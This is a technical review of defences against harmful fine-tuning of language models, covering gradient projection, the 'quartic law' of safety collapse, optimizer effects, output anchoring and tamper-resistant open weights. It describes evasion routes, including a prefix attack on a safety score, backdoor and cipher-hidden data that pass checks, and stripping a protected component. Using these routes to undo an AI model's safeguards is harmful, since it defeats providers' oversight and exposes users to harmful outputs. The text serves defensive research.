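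Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse 98% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 1,000 conversations to summarise and 100 harmful examples. GradShield reduced this rate to 1%, while Llama Guard, a filter that looks for harmful text, reduced it to 7%. The difference was larger when the added examples looked harmless but trained the model to take on an obedient identity. GradShield reduced the rate from 75% to 1% in that case, and Llama Guard reduced it to 53%.

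GradShield had more trouble when most of the data was harmful:

| Harmful share | No defence | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The paper's summary reports rates consistently below 6%, but not every row here is below that. At a 90% harmful share, two searches still left an unsafe model, which a provider with a strict safety check would have to reject.

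Hu and colleagues also tried to evade the score by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this". The defended model then failed to refuse 7% of harmful requests, compared with 100% for the undefended model. This adaptive test is useful but limited, because it changes only the opening words and does not search for examples that receive a low score. The threat model also excludes backdoors and harmful data hidden in a cipher, since a model trained on either could pass the safety check and still answer harmful requests when given the trigger or the cipher.

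## Why orthogonality to a safety gradient may not preserve safety

SafeGrad and the null-space methods keep each update at right angles to something the provider wants to protect, such as a safety gradient or a set of stored inputs. This preserves a model's refusals only if four things are true:

- Safety depends on identifiable directions in parameter space, and useful learning can mostly do without them.
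- Those directions stay where they are while the model trains.
- The optimiser takes the step that the defence projected.
- The defender runs the training.

Any of the four can fail.

### Whether refusals have directions of their own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-aligned version and took the main directions of the difference as candidates. They found a second set of candidates by training the base models only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on data that was 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the weight change along the candidate directions.

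Removing the main alignment directions reduced harmfulness and maths accuracy together. It reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. If the alignment directions mainly affected safety, removing them should have reduced harmfulness much faster than accuracy.

The reverse test keeps only the part of the weight change that lies along the candidate directions. For Qwen-2.5 3B, the results were:

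| Share of alignment directions kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Top quarter | 64% | 1.58 |
| Top half | 65% | 1.69 |
| Top three quarters | 68% | 1.76 |
| Whole weight change | 73% | 1.99 |

With three quarters of the directions, the model kept 58% of the gain in accuracy and 56% of the rise in harmfulness.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. Useful training overlapped most with harmful training in the aligned models, and with safety training in the models trained only on safe answers. Safety and harmful training did not overlap most in either case, though one might expect them to because they push refusals in opposite directions.

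This is good evidence against defences that rely on a fixed list of safety directions taken from weight differences. It is weaker evidence against SafeGrad, which measures its safety gradient directly and projects every gradient during training. Ponkshe and colleagues projected the weight change once, after training had finished, so the model had no chance to learn the same skill another way.

Other researchers have found that safety is concentrated in a few directions. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly a model's output probabilities change as its parameters move in each direction. Among the 64 strongest directions in each part of a model, the strongest accounted for 49% of the total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting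 Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that gradients from training a model to refuse harmful requests resemble one another and lie mostly in a small subspace.

These results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a few directions can matter greatly for refusals and also matter for other tasks. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that the refusal gradients resembled gradients on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous much more than they resembled gradients on ordinary harmless requests.

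### The quartic law

Even if the sensitive directions exist and the first fine-tuning gradient avoids them, later gradients may not. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training path can bend towards these directions, and that the damage then grows with the fourth power of training time.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss at the original parameters $\theta_0$, and let $H$ describe the curvature of that loss. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for safe behaviour, with its main directions in the columns of $P$. The argument assumes that the original model already behaves ideally on the safety examples, and adds three conditions:

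- **Concentration.** Each direction in $P$ has a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in $F$, and all the other directions together contribute almost nothing.
- **A safe start.** The task gradient is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so $\|PP^\top g\|\le\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
- **Coupling.** The curvature of the task loss turns later gradients towards the sensitive directions, so $\|F^{1/2}PP^\top Hg\|\ge a$ for some $a>0$.

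Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous path, which gradient descent approaches as its steps get smaller. Training time $t$ is then the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For small $t$,

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second has a significant one. Movement along these directions therefore grows like $t^2$. The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows like $t^4$.

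A model with two parameters shows the effect. Let the task loss be $-x-cxy$ and the safety loss be $\lambda y^2/2$, so that only $y$ matters for safety, and start training at $x=y=0$. The task gradient there is $(-1,0)$, exactly perpendicular to the sensitive direction. Gradient descent increases $x$ at rate $1+cy$ and $y$ at rate $cx$. Early in training $x\approx t$, so

$$y\approx\frac{ct^2}{2},\qquad \text{safety loss}\approx\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{ct^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}.$$

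With $c=1$ and $\lambda=100$, the safety loss is about 0.001 at $t=0.1$, 0.02 at $t=0.2$ and 0.32 at $t=0.4$. Each doubling of the training time multiplies this loss by 16, so safety can seem to collapse suddenly even though the loss grows smoothly.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of this account experimentally. They found that the Fisher matrix for safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored each finished weight change by how far it extended along those directions. When they trained all the parameters, this score separated most of the datasets that broke safety from the benign ones. It missed one set of 100 ordinary-looking examples that earlier researchers had selected because training on them damages refusals. When they used LoRA instead, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

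The damage also varied widely between models. After full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems, harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B. Springer and colleagues did not track the damage over time, so these experiments do not test whether it grows with the fourth power of time. They also did not measure the coupling, which they say would take too much computation.

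Guo and colleagues also found that harmless examples selected for low conflict with safety still badly weakened refusals. Across their experiments, models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. Neither group projected any gradients in these runs.

### Projecting every step

In the two-parameter example, the task gradient at any point is $(-1-cy,\,-cx)$. Projection removes its $y$ component and leaves $(-1-cy,\,0)$, so projecting at every step keeps $y$ at exactly zero. The safety loss therefore stays at zero for any learning rate and any length of training. The same holds with more parameters, because the sum of steps perpendicular to a fixed set of directions is also perpendicular to them.

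The quartic law therefore applies most directly to training that starts orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then continues without correction. Springer and colleagues present the law as a blind spot of null-space projections and gradient filters in general. Elsewhere they say that drift is inevitable unless the defender continuously updates the projection. In this example the defender does not need to update the projection, because the sensitive direction never moves.

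Conflict projection also works here, after a small initial increase in $y$. The safety gradient is $(0,\lambda y)$, which is zero at the start, as with SafeGrad's KL loss. The projection therefore doesn't correct the first two steps, and $y$ reaches $c\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. From the third step on, the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, and the projection removes its $y$ component. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, $y$ never exceeds 0.0001.

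### When the sensitive directions move

In practice, the defender is likely to estimate the sensitive direction with some error, because the safety gradient comes from a small batch of trusted examples. A slightly misaimed projection can make the safety loss higher early in training, and lower later, than it would be without projection. Suppose the projection removes a direction tilted about 6 degrees away from $y$. It then turns part of the large, harmless movement along $x$ into movement along $y$. With $c=1$ and $\lambda=100$ as before, the safety loss at $t=0.1$ is about 0.005, roughly four times its value without projection. At $t=0.4$ it is still below 0.1, compared with 0.32 without projection.

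A direction that was right at the start can also become wrong. Change the safety loss to

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(y-\frac{cx^2}{2}\right)^2 .$$

At the starting point this has the same gradient and curvature as before, so the sensitive direction is again $y$. But the safe region is now the curve $y=cx^2/2$, and the sensitive direction turns as the model moves along it. With $c=1$, $\lambda=100$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the approximate safety losses at $t=0.4$ are:

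| Defence | Fixed sensitive direction | Turning sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.31 | 0.0013 |
| Removing the original direction at every step | 0 | 0.32 |
| Removing the current direction at every step | 0 | 0.0002 |

When the direction turns, the outdated projection holds $y$ at zero while the safe curve bends away, so the safety loss grows as $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, the same rate as in the quartic law. Recalculating the direction nearly eliminates the problem. A small error remains because each step is straight and the safe region is curved, but smaller steps would reduce it.

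This example also shows a gap in the quartic law. All three conditions hold, yet training without projection follows the safe curve closely, and with very small steps the damage grows only like $t^8$. The proof leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which can be larger than the $t^4$ term for small $t$. An appendix covers sensitive directions that turn, but only if they turn slowly enough relative to the strength of the coupling, which they do not here. The law therefore describes one way fine-tuning can damage safety, but its three conditions do not guarantee that damage.

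There is some evidence that safety-related directions move in real models. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked a refusal-linked direction in the activations of three language models. The direction drifted throughout ordinary instruction training, most in the early stages. *RefusalGuard* (2026) models refusals with a cone of activation directions instead of a single one, and suggests that fine-tuning may change the cone's shape as well as move activations away from it. Both papers study activations, so they do not directly show how far the sensitive directions in parameter space turn.

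Guo and colleagues measured curvature in parameter space before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In one part of the last layer, the greatest safety curvature became 11.2 times as large, while the equivalent for science questions became 1.2 times as large. The sensitivity of refusals can therefore change quickly, though a change in size does not establish a change in direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through training on 5,000 ordinary instructions and found that its parameters drifted steadily in directions associated with unsafe behaviour. That run did not use projection, so it shows that a defence is needed but not that projection would fail.

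The most direct evidence comes from the OGPSA experiment described earlier, in which the projection protected accuracy only when Sun and colleagues regularly recalculated the reference directions.

### How Adam changes the step

As the SafeGrad example with AdamW showed, a correct projection can still fail if the optimiser rescales the step afterwards. Adam, on which AdamW is based, keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squared entries. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, it updates each parameter by

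$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large recent gradients have their steps scaled down more than others.

Suppose the safety gradient is $r=(1,1)$ and the projected task gradient is $(3,-3)$, which is perpendicular to it. SafeGrad adds the two and passes $(4,-2)$ to the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, a small step changes the safety loss by

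$$-\gamma\,(4,-2)\cdot(1,1)=-2\gamma,$$

so the model becomes slightly safer by this measure. Now suppose the first parameter has recently had gradients ten times as large as the second, and Adam multiplies the two entries by 0.1 and 1. Ignoring the averaging of past gradients, the step follows $(0.4,-2)$ and changes the safety loss by

$$-\gamma\,(0.4,-2)\cdot(1,1)=+1.6\gamma .$$

The safety loss rises even though the projection was exact and the update included the safety gradient. In this example, the provider would have to weight the safety gradient by about 2.5 instead of 1 to stop the rise.

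Rescaling does no harm when the sensitive direction is a single parameter, as in the earlier example with $y$, because multiplying the entries of $(-1,0)$ by any two numbers leaves the second at zero. But in a language model, a safety gradient will usually involve many parameters. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes a related problem with symmetries, which are changes to a network's parameters that leave its outputs the same. Adam's scaling respects a symmetry only if that symmetry does no more than reorder the parameters.

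The averages cause a second problem, because each past gradient in $m$ was perpendicular to the safety gradient at its own step, which may differ from the current safety gradient. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and this movement can have a component along the safety gradient.

A provider can fix all this by projecting last, but the projection has to apply to the complete parameter change, including AdamW's weight decay. In the example, $(0.4,-2)$ conflicts with $(1,1)$, and conflict projection turns it into $(1.2,-1.2)$, which leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order.

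### Anchoring outputs instead of directions

*Safety Anchor* supports its argument that attackers can avoid constrained directions with several tests. One test confined harmful training to a small, randomly chosen set of directions, and the model still learned to give harmful answers in every trial. Another limited how far the parameters could move. The share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% while the distance from the original parameters stayed almost the same.

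These results are evidence against defences that block a fixed list of directions or limit total movement. They are weaker evidence against SafeGrad, which recalculates its safety gradient at every step and can respond to a new route if that route changes the model's answers to the trusted prompts.

The method in *Safety Anchor* constrains what the model produces for a few dangerous requests. Just before choosing a word, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, $h$, called the final hidden state. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a fixed vector for each possible word to obtain that word's score. Before fine-tuning, the provider records the original model's hidden state $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for each request $x$ in a small set $A$ of anchor prompts. During fine-tuning, it adds the penalty

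$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)=\frac1{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

to the loss, with a weight of 50 in the main experiments.

If the penalty were zero and the output layer unchanged, the model would have the same probabilities as before for the first word of its answer to each anchor prompt, even if its other parameters had changed. The recorded states also stay fixed, so the provider does not need to track a moving direction. But this guarantee covers only the first word of answers to the anchor prompts, and in practice the penalty is not exactly zero. Protection on other harmful requests depends on how well the constraint generalises.

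The defence generalised well in the experiments. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes through data that was 10% harmful gave an average harmful score over four tasks of 70.70% without a defence and 5.68% with eight anchor prompts. Average task performance was almost unchanged. On film reviews, a single anchor prompt reduced the score from 67.8% to about 6%, and eight anchors kept it to 7.3% when 30% of the data was harmful. The defence also reduced harmful answers to prompts with a backdoor trigger from 65.68% to 4.70%.

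A single anchor may have worked because the original model's hidden states for harmful requests were close together, at an average distance of about 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. With the penalty on a middle layer instead, more than half of the answers were harmful, apparently because later layers could undo its effect.

The anchors, the harmful training data and the main test prompts all came from separate parts of the BeaverTails dataset, which favours the defence, as with SafeGrad. The paper does not test the method against an attacker who designs the upload around the anchors. It also does not compare the method with SafeGrad, whose KL loss also keeps the model's outputs on trusted prompts close to those of the original model. Both methods require the provider to run the fine-tuning.

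### When the attacker runs the training

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can leave the projection out of the training code. *Gradient Immunity* makes the same point about all defences that act during or after fine-tuning. Developers of open models have therefore tried to change the weights before release so that later harmful training fails.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six of these defences, none of which is a gradient projection, on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of the defences train the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations change, or to withstand a simulated harmful training step. Others try to make harmful training destroy the model's general abilities. The researchers trained every defended model on the same harmful data for three full passes at each of three learning rates,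 and measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and the smallest rise was 0.022. The count of 72 includes even tiny rises, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to final harmfulness. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

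The defender did better in some other runs. The VAA defence kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model started with an accuracy of 42.5% on general knowledge and reasoning questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. On Qwen3-8B with the same defence, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker was left with a much less capable model.

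Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once and used a single harmful dataset, so the exact differences between defences are uncertain. They varied only the length of training, so an attacker who adapted the training to each defence might do better.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method meant to prepare models for longer attacks. PATCHER simulates many steps of harmful training, records the total change in the parameters, and trains the model to behave safely even after that change. It reuses each recorded change for several training steps to save computation. In tests on a small Qwen model, the benefit depended on the attacker's data. After training on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER-trained model complied with 18.2% of harmful requests, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After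 training on another, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%.

*Gradient Immunity* takes a different approach, in which the provider publishes most of the model but protects one small component from changes. The component sits after the model's last main layer and blocks the gradients of harmful examples before they reach earlier layers. It uses a matrix $W$ that sends the hidden states of known harmful examples to zero, and turns a hidden state $h$, written as a row, into

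$$O(h)=(hWh^\top)\,h .$$

When $hW=0$, every term in the gradient with respect to $h$ is zero, so the example contributes no update to the earlier layers. The output is also zero, so a second component that normally restores $h$ cannot recover it. The practical version therefore blocks the gradient whenever $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ is below a threshold, which the provider sets before release.

The tests covered two models and three harmful datasets. With the defence, harmful training did not raise the rate of harmful answers in any of the six settings, whereas without a defence it raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 1% to 74% on one dataset. This result follows almost directly from the set-up. The provider had used the attacker's training examples to choose $W$ or the threshold, so the component blocked all of them. It also blocked some harmless examples. On the most difficult dataset, one model could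 still train on only 79% of the safe examples and the other on only 69%.

Harmful examples unlike the provider's may get through, and their updates can gradually change the hidden states the blocking depends on. The threat model also excludes anyone who removes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected component. The paper's proposal for making removal harder is to merge the component with neighbouring parts of the model, but the only support for this is a theoretical discussion.
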